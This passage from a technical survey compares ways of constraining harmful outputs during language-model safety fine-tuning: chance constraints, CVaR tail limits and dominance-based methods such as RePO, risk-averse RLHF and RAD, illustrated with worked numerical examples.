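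This kind of surrogate is safe but conservative. Model B, for example, satisfies a 1% limit on the probability of a score above 5 but fails the surrogate, because the average of its worst 1% of scores is 20. The ramp depends on how far a score exceeds the threshold, so a developer who chose a chance constraint because the scores were unreliable still has to rely on them.

Entesari and Fazlyab needed a surrogate for their rule that at most 5% of safety examples may show a drop in log-probability above 0.1. They use a ramp of width 0.1, which therefore starts at a drop of zero, and their condition simplifies to

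$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\text{drop})\big]\le 0.005.$$

The surrogate in effect limits an average in which improvements cannot offset losses. The original constraint would allow 5% of examples to show a drop of 1 in log-probability, which cuts a response's probability by 63%. The surrogate allows such a drop on at most 0.5% of examples.

Their training procedure follows the ordinary fine-tuning gradient unless that step would push the surrogate towards its limit too fast, in which case it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. This roughly doubles the time per step. In one experiment, half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen-3.5-4B's share of harmful answers to harmful prompts from 35% to 55%, while the constrained procedure kept it at 34%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 79% to 91% without the constraint and was 78% with it. The constraint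 thus preserved the models' existing safety, which was low. None of the seven rival defences tested combines the same update rule with a limit on the average drop, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of limiting a frequency.

### Training on sampled responses

A policy gradient avoids some of these problems. Entesari and Fazlyab used a fixed set of responses, so the model's parameters affected only the scores and the optimiser had to differentiate the indicator. When the model samples its own responses, each response has a fixed score and the parameters affect how often it appears. The gradient is then

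$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{P}(C>t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{C>t\}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The indicator appears only as a factor of 0 or 1, and the program never differentiates it. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derived the corresponding formula for agents that must stay safe throughout a task. Earlier methods used a lower bound on the probability of safety or a smooth approximation to the indicator. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, uses an approximation whose gradient approaches the correct one as the smoothing decreases.

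The non-convexity also disappears if training can search over all policies. In the dial example, the decision is a single setting, but a policy is a probability distribution. If one of two policies is chosen at random for each query, the frequency of harm is the average of the two policies' frequencies, so a mixture of two acceptable policies is always acceptable. The problem is still non-convex in the parameters of a neural network, as it is for a limit on average harm.

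The remaining problem is a lack of information. If one response in a million is harmful, 99.9% of batches of 1,000 responses contain no violation. The estimated gradient is then exactly zero, even if some responses came close to the threshold. Chen and colleagues have the reverse problem, because their basic estimate uses an indicator of safety and is zero whenever any step of a run is unsafe. They replace part of that indicator with an estimate of the probability that the rest of the run will be safe. They prove that this reduces the variance of one factor in the gradient, but describe the lower variance of the whole estimate as an intuition. For a language model, a comparable estimate would predict after each token how likely the finished response is to be harmful, which would provide some information even when no harmful response appears.

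A graded score can therefore be useful in training even if the developer cares only about how often harmful outputs occur. The developer could train the model with a ramp-shaped score and test the finished model with yes-or-no judgements of harm.

### Severity above the threshold

The main objection to a chance constraint is that it treats all violations alike. With a threshold of 5, scores of 6 and 100 count equally, and a score of 4.9 does not count. Making a harmful response less severe therefore helps satisfy the constraint only if it brings the score below the threshold.

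This can matter even when the constraint holds. Suppose two responses to a prompt have harm scores of 10 and 100, and the more harmful one gets 0.5 more reward because it is more detailed. Both receive the same penalty, so their relative odds depend only on the reward and the reference policy. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the more harmful response relative to the other by about 148, even if violations remain rare overall.

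A developer can respond by setting several thresholds, each with its own limit:

$$\mathbb{P}(C>t_k)\le\varepsilon_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K.$$

For example, the limits might be that at most 1% of outputs score above 5 and at most 0.01% score above 50. Model A would fail the first limit and Model B the second. Each limit has its own multiplier, so the penalty rises in steps as the score crosses each threshold.

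With scores capped at 100, the single limit of 1% of outputs scoring above 5 lets the average excess over 5 reach 0.95. Adding the second limit reduces this maximum to 0.455. More thresholds would give finer control, but the constraint would still not distinguish between scores that fall between the same two neighbouring thresholds, or between scores above the highest one. Limits on rarer, more severe outputs also need more data to test.

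In *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Mohandas (2026) suggests a variant that ranks kinds of failure, such as unsafe content, factual errors and poor style. The system checks the limit on the most important kind first and considers the others only if that limit holds.

Using several thresholds answers the objection well if a scorer can sort harms into a few ordered levels. Unlike a limit on average harm, this approach doesn't require a developer to decide how many minor harms equal one catastrophe, but someone still has to choose a tolerable frequency for each level.

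### Allowing no harmful outputs

Peng and colleagues try to approach the almost-sure constraint, the case $\varepsilon=0$, with rectified policy optimisation (RePO). Their threshold is 0, and they replace the harm score with $\max(C,0)$, which is zero for safe responses and cannot be negative. Its average is zero exactly when harmful responses have probability zero. The requirement is therefore equivalent to

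$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C,0)\big]=0.$$

Peng and colleagues turn this into a contest between a policy and a penalty weight $\lambda$. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C,0)\big],$$

while the penalty weight takes whatever value makes the result worst. For a policy with no violations the last term is zero, and the weight makes no difference. For any other policy, the penalty can grow without limit, so no amount of reward can make up for it.

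The equivalence depends on this unlimited growth. If the average excess is 0.01, a weight of 100 subtracts one point of reward, so the violations still raise the net reward if they add more than one point. At a weight of 10,000, they would have to add more than 100 points. With any fixed weight, some violations are mild or rare enough that the reward they add exceeds the penalty. The same is true of the fixed-penalty guarantee of Pandit and colleagues, since the weight it requires goes to infinity as the permitted excess goes to zero.

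The training loop works as follows:

1. The model samples a batch of responses, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. The program separates responses that score 0 or less from those that score above 0.
3. For the safe responses, it updates the model to increase reward alone. For the unsafe ones, it uses reward minus $\lambda$ times harm, divided by $1+\lambda$.
4. It adds a multiple of the batch's average excess to the penalty weight, up to a maximum:

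$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\min\Big(\lambda+\alpha\,\overline{\max(C,0)},\;\lambda_{\max}\Big).$$

The bar denotes the batch average. This average is never negative, so the weight can only rise or stay the same, whereas a Lagrange multiplier can also fall. The program separates the responses by their raw scores because the quantity PPO uses in its updates measures harm relative to the model's usual output, and a response can be less harmful than usual but still unsafe.

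The maximum weight was 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B, so neither run could reach the limit in which the two problems are equivalent. Capping the weight may not have made much difference. For the objective as written, with $\lambda=15$ and the paper's $\beta$ of 0.05, the ideal policy would divide the odds of a response scoring 1 by $e^{300}$. The trained Alpaca model still gave unsafe responses to about 4% of test prompts, so imperfect training probably mattered more than the cap.

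With a finite weight, RePO penalises the average excess rather than the frequency of harm. If every response exceeded the threshold by 0.001, all would be violations, but the average excess would be only 0.001. The ramp avoids this by starting below the threshold. RePO still stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, and it penalises each violation in proportion to its size.

A more basic obstacle concerns the support of a policy, the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call a training method support-preserving if every response that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. They include RLHF and related methods, provided that these do not set any probabilities to exactly zero. Their theorem makes three assumptions about a given prompt:

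- The original model has a positive probability of responding harmfully.
- Training does not make possible any response that was impossible before.
- Training multiplies the probability of essentially every harmful response by a factor greater than zero.

The trained model's probability of harm is then a sum of positive terms, so it is positive too. The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which is reasonable for language models because neither softmax sampling nor a finite penalty makes any probability exactly zero.

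The theorem rules out $\varepsilon=0$ for these methods but is compatible with any positive limit, however small. Suppose the original model responds harmfully 1% of the time and training divides the odds of a harmful response by $e^{30}$. A service with a billion queries a day would then produce, on average, one harmful response in about 3,000 years. Dutt and colleagues say they do not claim that alignment is impossible or that existing systems are inevitably unsafe.

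The KL penalty does little to prevent a policy from eliminating harmful responses. If a reference policy produces them with probability $p$, removing them all and rescaling the rest gives a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is only $-\ln(1-p)$, or about 0.01 when $p$ is 1%. A perfect filter that rejected harmful responses and sampled again would produce exactly this policy. Real filters misclassify some responses, and excluding improbable tokens removes only the harmful texts that contain such a token.

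### Testing each prompt before answering

A pooled chance constraint can hold even if the model always responds harmfully to a few prompts. Mohandas applies the constraint to each prompt separately, after training. For a prompt $x$, the probability that a sampled answer is invalid must satisfy

$$R(x)\le\varepsilon(x),$$

where $\varepsilon(x)$ is the risk budget for that prompt. The work concerns hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, though the same test would apply to harmful responses.

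The system repeatedly samples an answer, and an automatic verifier marks it as valid or invalid. After $n$ samples, the system compares the observed share of invalid answers, $\hat{R}_n$, with the risk budget, using the margin

$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\big)}{2n}}.$$

If $\hat{R}_n+r_n\le\varepsilon(x)$, the system declares the prompt feasible and returns the next answer it samples. If $\hat{R}_n-r_n>\varepsilon(x)$, it declares the prompt infeasible and gives no answer. It also abstains if it reaches the maximum number of samples without a decision. The margin $r_n$ is wider than for a single test because the system checks the result after every sample. Mohandas designed the margin so that the probability of a wrong verdict is at most $\delta$, provided the samples are independent.

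The experiment used Llama-3.3-70B, a risk budget of 40%, a maximum of 40 samples and $\delta=0.05$. The system declared feasible all of the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. It took an average of 9.3 samples for easy questions and 6.1 for hard ones. Both averages are too low for the margin in the theorem. That margin does not fall to 40% until the 17th sample, so the system needs at least 17 samples to accept a question, even if every answer is valid. It needs at least seven to reject one, even if every answer is invalid. The experiment apparently used a narrower margin.

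The per-prompt test would catch one version of Model B, in which all the harm comes from one prompt in 500. It would reject that prompt after seven samples and answer the rest. If the model instead had a 0.2% chance of harm on every prompt, a 40% budget would let every prompt through. With a 1% budget, each prompt would need about 32,000 samples without a violation.

Another weakness is that the user receives a new sample that the verifier has not checked. If the verifier is reliable, returning an answer that has already passed would be safer, although the theorem does not cover that choice. The test is more useful for deciding in advance which prompts a model should not answer.

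## Limiting the average of the worst outputs

A tail-risk constraint restricts both how often severe outputs occur and how severe they are. Every score in the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ is at least $\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C)$, so the average of those scores, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)$, is too. A limit on CVaR is therefore at least as strict as the chance constraint with the same threshold and $\varepsilon$. For example, if the worst 1% of scores average at most 15, at most 1% of outputs can score above 15. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) noted in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* that an investment portfolio with low CVaR necessarily has low value at risk.

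For scores that cannot be negative, the constraint also allows fewer outputs at higher levels of severity. Suppose a fraction $q$ of outputs score above $s$, where $s$ is higher than the limit $d$. These outputs contribute at least $qs/\varepsilon$ to the tail average, so $q$ can be at most $\varepsilon d/s$. With a limit of 15 on the average of the worst 1%, at most 0.3% of outputs can score above 50 and at most 0.15% can score above 100. With chance constraints, a developer would have to set a separate limit for each threshold.

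A limit on the average gives much weaker protection. Non-negative costs that average at most $d$ can still have a CVaR as high as $d/\varepsilon$, as Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) note in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, a paper on training simulated robots and vehicles. Model B reaches this bound, with an average of 0.2 across all outputs and 20 across the worst 1%.

Safe responses outside the tail cannot offset harmful ones inside it. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, give this as a reason to prefer CVaR to an expected-cost constraint. However, safe responses inside the tail can still offset harmful ones. If 1% of responses have a harm score of +5 and the rest have −10, the worst 5% average −7 and the model meets a limit of 0. Setting the minimum harm score to zero prevents this, as it does for the overall average.

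### When scores are tied

Averaging the scores above the quantile can give the wrong CVaR when many outputs share the same score, as with Model B. In *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) explain how to calculate CVaR for any distribution.

Let $v=\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C)$, and let $p=\mathbb{P}(C>v)$, which is never more than $\varepsilon$. The general formula is

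$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)=\frac{p}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[C\mid C>v]+\Big(1-\frac{p}{\varepsilon}\Big)v.$$

The first term covers the outputs above the quantile. The second fills the rest of the tail with outputs that score exactly $v$. If no output scores above $v$, the first term is zero and CVaR equals $v$. For example, with six equally likely responses and a tail fraction of 5/12, the tail contains two and a half responses. The worst two each get a weight of 2/5, and the third worst gets 1/5.

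Averaging every score at or above the quantile is no better as a shortcut. For Model B at $\varepsilon=1\%$, the quantile is 0, so the average includes every output and equals 0.2. This average would jump to 100 as the tail fraction fell below 0.2%, whereas CVaR has no such jumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev set out the general case in a second paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002).

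### CVaR as a minimum

The definition is awkward to use in training, because the quantile moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper offers a way round this:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a trial threshold. Raising it by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and takes it off the excess of every output above the threshold. The slope of the expression is therefore

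$$1-\frac{\mathbb{P}(C>\eta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is negative while more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outputs score above $\eta$, and positive once fewer do. The minimum is thus at the quantile $v$, where the expression equals

$$v+\frac{p}{\varepsilon}\big(\mathbb{E}[C\mid C>v]-v\big),$$

which is the general formula with its terms rearranged. A program that minimises over $\eta$ finds the quantile and the tail average together.

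For Model A and a tail fraction of 1%, the expression between $\eta=0$ and $\eta=10$ is

$$\eta+\frac{0.02\,(10-\eta)}{0.01}=20-\eta.$$

It falls to 10 at $\eta=10$. Beyond that point no output exceeds the threshold, and the expression is simply $\eta$, which rises. The minimum is 10. For Model B, the expression between 0 and 100 is

$$\eta+\frac{0.002\,(100-\eta)}{0.01}=20+0.8\eta,$$

and its minimum is 20, at $\eta=0$.

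The formula also shows why the best ramp-shaped surrogate for a chance constraint amounts to a limit on CVaR. If the ramp starts at $\eta=t-s$, the condition $\eta+\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\eta,0)]/\varepsilon\le t$ rearranges to $\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\eta,0)]/s\le\varepsilon$, which is the ramp condition.

Any other value of $\eta$ gives a number at least as high as the true CVaR. Training with a poor threshold but an accurate average can therefore overstate the tail harm but not understate it.

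### A limit on the tail during training

With $\eta$ held fixed, a CVaR limit is an expected-cost constraint on a modified score, $\max(C-\eta,0)$. The Lagrangian method then works as before, and the ideal policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[r(x,y)-\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}\max\big(C(x,y)-\eta,\,0\big)\Big]\Big).$$

The penalty is zero for responses that score below the threshold and grows with the score above it. In the earlier example, two responses scored 10 and 100, and training under a chance constraint could favour the worse one because it earned 0.5 more reward. With $\eta=10$, $\varepsilon=1\%$ and a multiplier of only 0.0001, the CVaR penalty subtracts 0.9 from the worse response's reward, which more than cancels its advantage.

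The threshold $\eta$ is not known in advance, though, which makes the problem harder than the other two. A random mixture of two acceptable policies may be unacceptable. Suppose one policy always scores 10, and another scores 100 in 0.1% of cases and 0 otherwise. The worst 1% of outputs average 10 under each policy. If a service picks one of them by coin toss for each query, 0.05% of its outputs score 100 and half score 10, so the worst 1% average 14.5. The zero-duality-gap theorem for expected values applies to each fixed $\eta$, but a developer still has to search over $\eta$.

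Keswani and colleagues apply a CVaR limit in control tasks. They train a network called a critic to predict the quantiles of an agent's future cost, and they estimate CVaR by averaging predicted quantiles from the tail. The policy maximises reward, plus a bonus for varied actions, minus $\lambda$ times this estimate. The multiplier itself changes according to

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\Big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\varepsilon-d\big)\Big),$$

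where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\varepsilon$ comes from the costs of recent episodes. Using observed costs here keeps the critic's errors out of the multiplier. The policy update still depends on the critic.

### Keeping the worst samples

Chaudhary and colleagues brought CVaR to language models with a simpler method, risk-averse RLHF. It has no separate cost model and no limit. A single reward model scores each response, with low scores for toxic or negative text, and training tries to raise the average of the lowest scores. Each iteration has four steps:

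1. The program draws a batch of $B$ prompts, and the model writes one continuation for each.
2. The reward model scores the continuations.
3. The program ranks them and keeps the $B_0$ with the lowest scores.
4. PPO updates the model on these alone, using the reward minus the KL penalty.

The number of continuations kept from each batch starts at the full batch size and then shrinks. For example, with 1,000 iterations, batches of 100 and a final tail fraction of 40%, a developer might keep all 100 continuations for the first 30 iterations, reduce the number steadily to 40 by iteration 950 and hold it there. Chaudhary and colleagues delay the selection because a model that trains only on its failures sees too few successes to learn from. For the same reason, they start with a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text.

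Keeping the worst samples is only an approximation to the CVaR gradient. If $R$ is the reward and $q$ its $\varepsilon$-quantile, the exact gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{R\le q\}\,(R-q)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The factor $R-q$ is never positive in the tail, so every response there becomes less likely or stays the same, with the largest decreases for the worst responses. PPO instead compares each response with a critic's prediction of its reward, so a tail response that is less bad than predicted can become more likely. This may still help a model respond better to a difficult prompt, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the tail average.

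The method ranks responses to different prompts together, so the pooled tail it works on tends to fill with responses to the most hostile prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues intended this emphasis. They compare settings with tail fractions from 20% to 40%, which include much more than the rare events that motivate the method.

### Choosing the tail fraction after training

Risk-averse RLHF trains a model for one fixed tail fraction. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single policy, $\pi(y\mid x,\varepsilon)$, that takes the tail fraction $\varepsilon$ as an input. A medical service could then set $\varepsilon$ to 10% and a creative-writing service could set it to 80% with the same model.

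Their objective uses the regularised reward,

$$G(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,\varepsilon)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

For rewards the bad tail is the lower one, so the minimum in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula becomes a maximum:

$$\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-G,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The right threshold varies with the prompt and the tail fraction, so a second network learns to predict it. In each round, the program draws a batch of prompts and a tail fraction for each, samples several responses for each pair, computes their regularised rewards and updates both networks.

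The update to the threshold network depends on the factor $1-\mathbf{1}\{G\le\eta\}/\varepsilon$. With a tail fraction of 10%, each response above the threshold pushes it up by one unit, and each response at or below the threshold pushes it down by nine. These updates balance when 10% of responses are at or below the threshold. The policy's update penalises responses below the threshold in proportion to their shortfall, multiplied by $1/\varepsilon$. Responses above the threshold all receive the same value, whatever their reward.

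Liu and colleagues tried several ways of giving the model the tail fraction. Writing it into the prompt gave unreliable control. Their preferred version stores five sets of adjustments to some of the model's attention parameters, and a small network turns the tail fraction into a weight for each set. For the smallest model they tested, with 70 million parameters, this adds about 1% to the parameter count.

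They trained on tail fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A theorem in the paper bounds the loss at values between these if the policy is close to optimal at the trained values and the best achievable CVaR changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$. The bound covers only the training interval, so it would not apply if a user asked for the worst 0.1%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted procedure exists for choosing the tail fraction, in language models or elsewhere. Work on energy systems typically uses values from 1% to 10%. They note that a user could loosen the limit by choosing a large value, and recommend that operators of high-stakes services restrict the range of values users can choose.

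Risk-averse RLHF and risk-conditioned fine-tuning both improve the tail of a regularised reward as far as they can, but neither is a safety constraint, because neither sets a limit $d$ on harm that the finished model has to meet. A low value of $G$ can also mean that a response is unhelpful, or that training has made it far more probable than it was under the reference policy. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that has become 100 times as probable loses 0.46 points even if it is harmless. The objective comes closest to controlling tail harm when the reward is the negative of the harm score, but then nothing in the score rewards usefulness.

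### Risk at each token and at chosen quantiles

Two other methods set explicit requirements, but neither limits the average harm of the worst complete responses. In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) start from an ordinary cost limit $d$ but compute the cost with a nested risk measure. Working backwards from the end of the response, they apply a risk measure at every token to the value of the possible continuations, rather than taking the CVaR of the finished response's score. They use either CVaR or the entropic risk measure, which averages exponentials of the score.

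Nesting is convenient because the value of a partial text depends only on the values one token later. It can also be very conservative. If CVaR averages over the worst 90% of outcomes at each of 100 tokens, the calculation can weight a single text at up to $1/0.9^{100}$, or about 38,000, times its actual probability. A developer who chose 90% as a mild setting could end up with a nearly worst-case criterion.

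The training procedure, RSA, has two stages. The first fits the policy to preferences about helpfulness. The second adjusts it to preferences about safety, using a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. The loss contains an extra term, the sequential risk ratio:

$$D(x,y)=\sum_t \Phi_{z\sim\pi_r}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_r(z\mid s_t)}{\pi(z\mid s_t)}\right).$$

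Here $\pi_r$ is the policy from the first stage, $s_t$ is the text up to token $t$ and $\Phi$ is the risk measure, applied over the possible next tokens $z$. If $\Phi$ were an ordinary average, this would be a sum of KL divergences. *Risk-Aware Direct Preference Optimization Under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang et al., 2025) uses such a ratio to limit how far a model departs from a reference model when training on a single set of preferences.

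In this loss, $\Phi$ acts on changes in token probabilities, not on harm scores. Harm enters through labels that mark which of two responses is safer, but not by how much. The practical version of RSA replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed, deliberately large weight on safety and then averages the parameters of the models from the two stages, so the limit $d$ no longer determines the result. The procedure most directly controls extreme drift from the first-stage policy. Limiting this drift may reduce severe harm but does not bound it.

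*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets users specify how much one or more rewards should improve at chosen quantiles. It enforces these requirements by adding terms to the reward. The method belongs with chance constraints, because a requirement on a quantile limits how often outputs fall below a given level. Responses below the lowest chosen quantile can get worse without violating any requirement.

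### Comparing whole distributions

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu and colleagues propose Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the trained policy's harm with the reference policy's at every quantile instead of relying on a single feature of the harm distribution. Ideally, the trained policy would achieve first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that its harm is no worse than the reference policy's at any quantile. It would then be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any harm threshold. Dominance also still holds if the harm scores are rescaled in a way that keeps their order.

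The ideal is demanding, and many pairs of distributions fail it in both directions. Neither Model A nor Model B dominates the other, since B is worse in the top 0.2% and A is worse between 0.2% and 2%. RAD therefore adds up the quantile improvements and requires the total to reach a target $\kappa$:

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\!\big(0,\;\mathrm{VaR}_u(C_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{VaR}_u(C_\pi)\big)\,du\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

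The weights $w(u)$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Without the maximum, the integral would be the difference between two weighted averages of quantiles,

$$\rho_w(C)=\int_0^1 w(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du.$$

$\rho_w$ is a spectral risk measure if worse quantiles never get less weight than better ones. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and spreading all the weight evenly over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ gives CVaR. RAD also uses weights that rise gradually towards the tail. For example, the weight $n(1-u)^{n-1}$, for a whole number $n$, gives the expected score of the worst of $n$ independent outputs.

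| Weight on $\mathrm{VaR}_u$ | What it measures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | Average score | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $2(1-u)$ | Worse of two outputs | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $100(1-u)^{99}$ | Worst of 100 outputs | 8.7 | 18.1 |
| $100$ if $u\le1\%$, otherwise $0$ | Average of the worst 1% | 10 | 20 |

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) control weighted averages of quantiles by calibrating a black-box system, without training the model.

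To train on its constraint, RAD treats the comparison as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the lowest-cost way to move one distribution onto another. Moving a unit of probability from a policy score $a$ to a reference score $b$ costs $\max(0,b-a)$. The lowest-cost plan pairs the scores by rank, starting with the worst of each, and its cost equals the total improvement with equal weights. RAD then adds an entropy term so that each policy score is matched with several reference scores and the total changes smoothly. Sinkhorn iteration, a fast algorithm, finds the plan with this term included by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix.

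The resulting policy gradient gives each response its regularised reward plus a safety bonus. The bonus is a sum over the policy's quantiles that are at least as high as the response's own score, so a less harmful response gets a larger bonus. In the published formula, each quantile contributes an amount between zero and a fixed maximum, so the bonus depends mainly on a response's rank. The worst response in a batch gets about the same bonus whether it scores 11 or 100. The exact derivative of a quantile also divides by the density of scores at that point, which would make the bonus reflect the distances between scores. Without that factor, the published gradient loses some of the sensitivity to severity that is the chief reason for using a tail measure, although severity still affects whether the total reaches $\kappa$ and hence how large the multiplier becomes.

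### A guarantee that counts only improvements

Chittepu and colleagues present RAD as controlling every spectral risk measure. The claim rests on an identity. Let $I$ be the weighted total of the improvements and $W$ the weighted total of the quantile increases, where the trained policy is worse than the reference. Then

$$\rho_w(C_\pi)=\rho_w(C_{\mathrm{ref}})-I+W.$$

The constraint ensures that $I\ge\kappa$ but does not limit $W$. Risk falls by at least $\kappa$ if no quantile gets worse, a condition that Chittepu and colleagues state in their corollary. They write that $W$ typically approaches zero near convergence.

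Suppose training lowers 99% of the quantiles by 20 points and raises the worst 1% by 100. With equal weights, the improvements total 19.8, which meets the target of 10 used in the experiments. The average falls by 18.8, as intended, but the average of the worst 1% rises by 100.

Concentrating the weights on the tail does not solve the problem. Suppose all the weight is on the worst 1%, and training lowers nine-tenths of that tail by 20 points but raises the most extreme tenth by 1,000. The weighted improvements total 18, so the policy again passes. The weighted increases total 100, so the CVaR that the weights were supposed to control rises by 82.

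The gradient does little to correct such a result. At a quantile where the policy is worse than the reference, the maximum in the constraint is zero, and it stays at zero after a small reduction in harm. Blurring the pairs reduces this problem by matching the quantile partly with higher reference scores, but the highest quantiles may have no higher reference scores to match.

A constraint on $W$ would be closer to the stated aim. Requiring $W=0$ with positive weights everywhere is the same as requiring dominance, and a limit on $W-I$ would directly control the chosen spectral measure. Both $W$ and $W-I$ would have to be estimated from the same few samples in the tail.

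### Too few samples in the tail

The scarcity of tail samples affects every method in this family, because only responses beyond the threshold contribute to a CVaR gradient. In a batch of 128, the worst 1% is little more than one response. The program must still generate and score the other 127, but it uses them only to locate the threshold.

For Model B, 77% of such batches contain no severe output, so the estimated CVaR and its gradient are both 0. In the remaining batches the estimate is at least 78, while the true value is 20. The estimates average about 18 because $\eta$ is chosen to minimise the formula on each sample, which biases the result downward. A multiplier that follows these estimates would usually drift down and occasionally jump up. Even with 10,000 responses per batch, the estimate would typically be off by about a fifth.

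Keswani and colleagues predict the tail with a critic, which uses information from earlier samples, but prediction errors matter more as the tail shrinks. They prove that if the predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of $e$, the error in CVaR is at most $e/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. At a tail fraction of 1%, this bound is ten times the quantile error. Another remedy is to sample difficult prompts more often and correct for this with weights. The reinforcement-learning algorithm that inspired Chaudhary and colleagues' risk-averse RLHF did something similar, but they adopted only its gradual schedule.

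The easiest remedy is to widen the tail, but this removes much of the reason for using CVaR. If harmless outputs score 0 and the tail contains all the harmful ones, CVaR equals the average harm divided by $\varepsilon$, as it did for Models A and B at 5%. A limit of 2 on the worst 10% is then the same as a limit of 0.2 on the average. The smallest tail fraction that Liu and colleagues train on is 10%. For a model that is harmful less often than that, a CVaR constraint at 10% would add nothing to a limit on the average. Their objective does not reduce to an average, because rewards have no natural floor, but its tail would consist mostly of ordinary poor answers.

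More samples would not help if the scores were wrong. Sarykalin and colleagues, writing about finance, observe that CVaR is better than a quantile when the extreme losses are well estimated but can do worse when they are not. Quantile estimates are more stable because they do not depend on how large those losses are. The same problem arises if a harm scorer was trained on few catastrophic responses. As a compromise, Sarykalin and colleagues suggest mixing CVaRs at several tail fractions. With equal weights on the worst 1%, the worst 10% and the whole distribution, Model A has a risk of 4.1 and Model B 7.4. A scorer that overrated the worst 1% by 30 points would raise this mixture by about 11, compared with 30 for the CVaR of the worst 1% alone.

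## What each limit implies about rare severe outputs

A limit guarantees only what is true of every policy that meets it, including the worst one. An optimiser that meets the limit while keeping reward high may do much better than this guarantee, because it selects which harmful outputs to suppress. The difference matters most for rare severe outputs. A limit on average harm guarantees little about them, yet an ideal optimiser under that limit suppresses them most. A chance constraint, which limits the probability that harm exceeds a threshold, restricts them directly if the threshold is high, but an ideal optimiser under it suppresses catastrophes no more than other violations.

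### What each limit guarantees

If scores cannot be negative and their average is at most $d$, then by Markov's inequality the fraction of outputs scoring $u$ or more is at most $d/u$. If CVaR is at most $t$, that fraction is at most $\varepsilon t/u$ for any $u$ above $t$. Model B reaches both bounds, since 0.2% of its outputs score 100, the most that either its average of 0.2 or its worst-1% average of 20 allows.

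A chance constraint puts no limit on how far above $t$ the violations lie. If the scale has a maximum $M$, the worst case is that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outputs score $M$ and all the others score $t$. For any tail fraction $\varepsilon'$ at least as large as $\varepsilon$, this gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon'}(C)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon M+(\varepsilon'-\varepsilon)\,t}{\varepsilon'}\;=\;t+\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon'}(M-t).$$

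If scores stop at 100 and at most 0.1% of outputs score above 5, for example, the worst 1% average at most 14.5.

The table gives the upper bounds for non-negative scores. Where $M$ appears, there is no bound unless the scale has a maximum.

| Limit | Fraction scoring at least $u$, for $u>t$ | Average score | Average of the worst fraction $\varepsilon'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$ | $d/u$ (any $u>0$) | $d$ | $d/\varepsilon'$ |
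| $\mathbb{P}(C>t)\le\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $t+\varepsilon(M-t)$ | $t+(\varepsilon/\varepsilon')(M-t)$ if $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$, otherwise $M$ |
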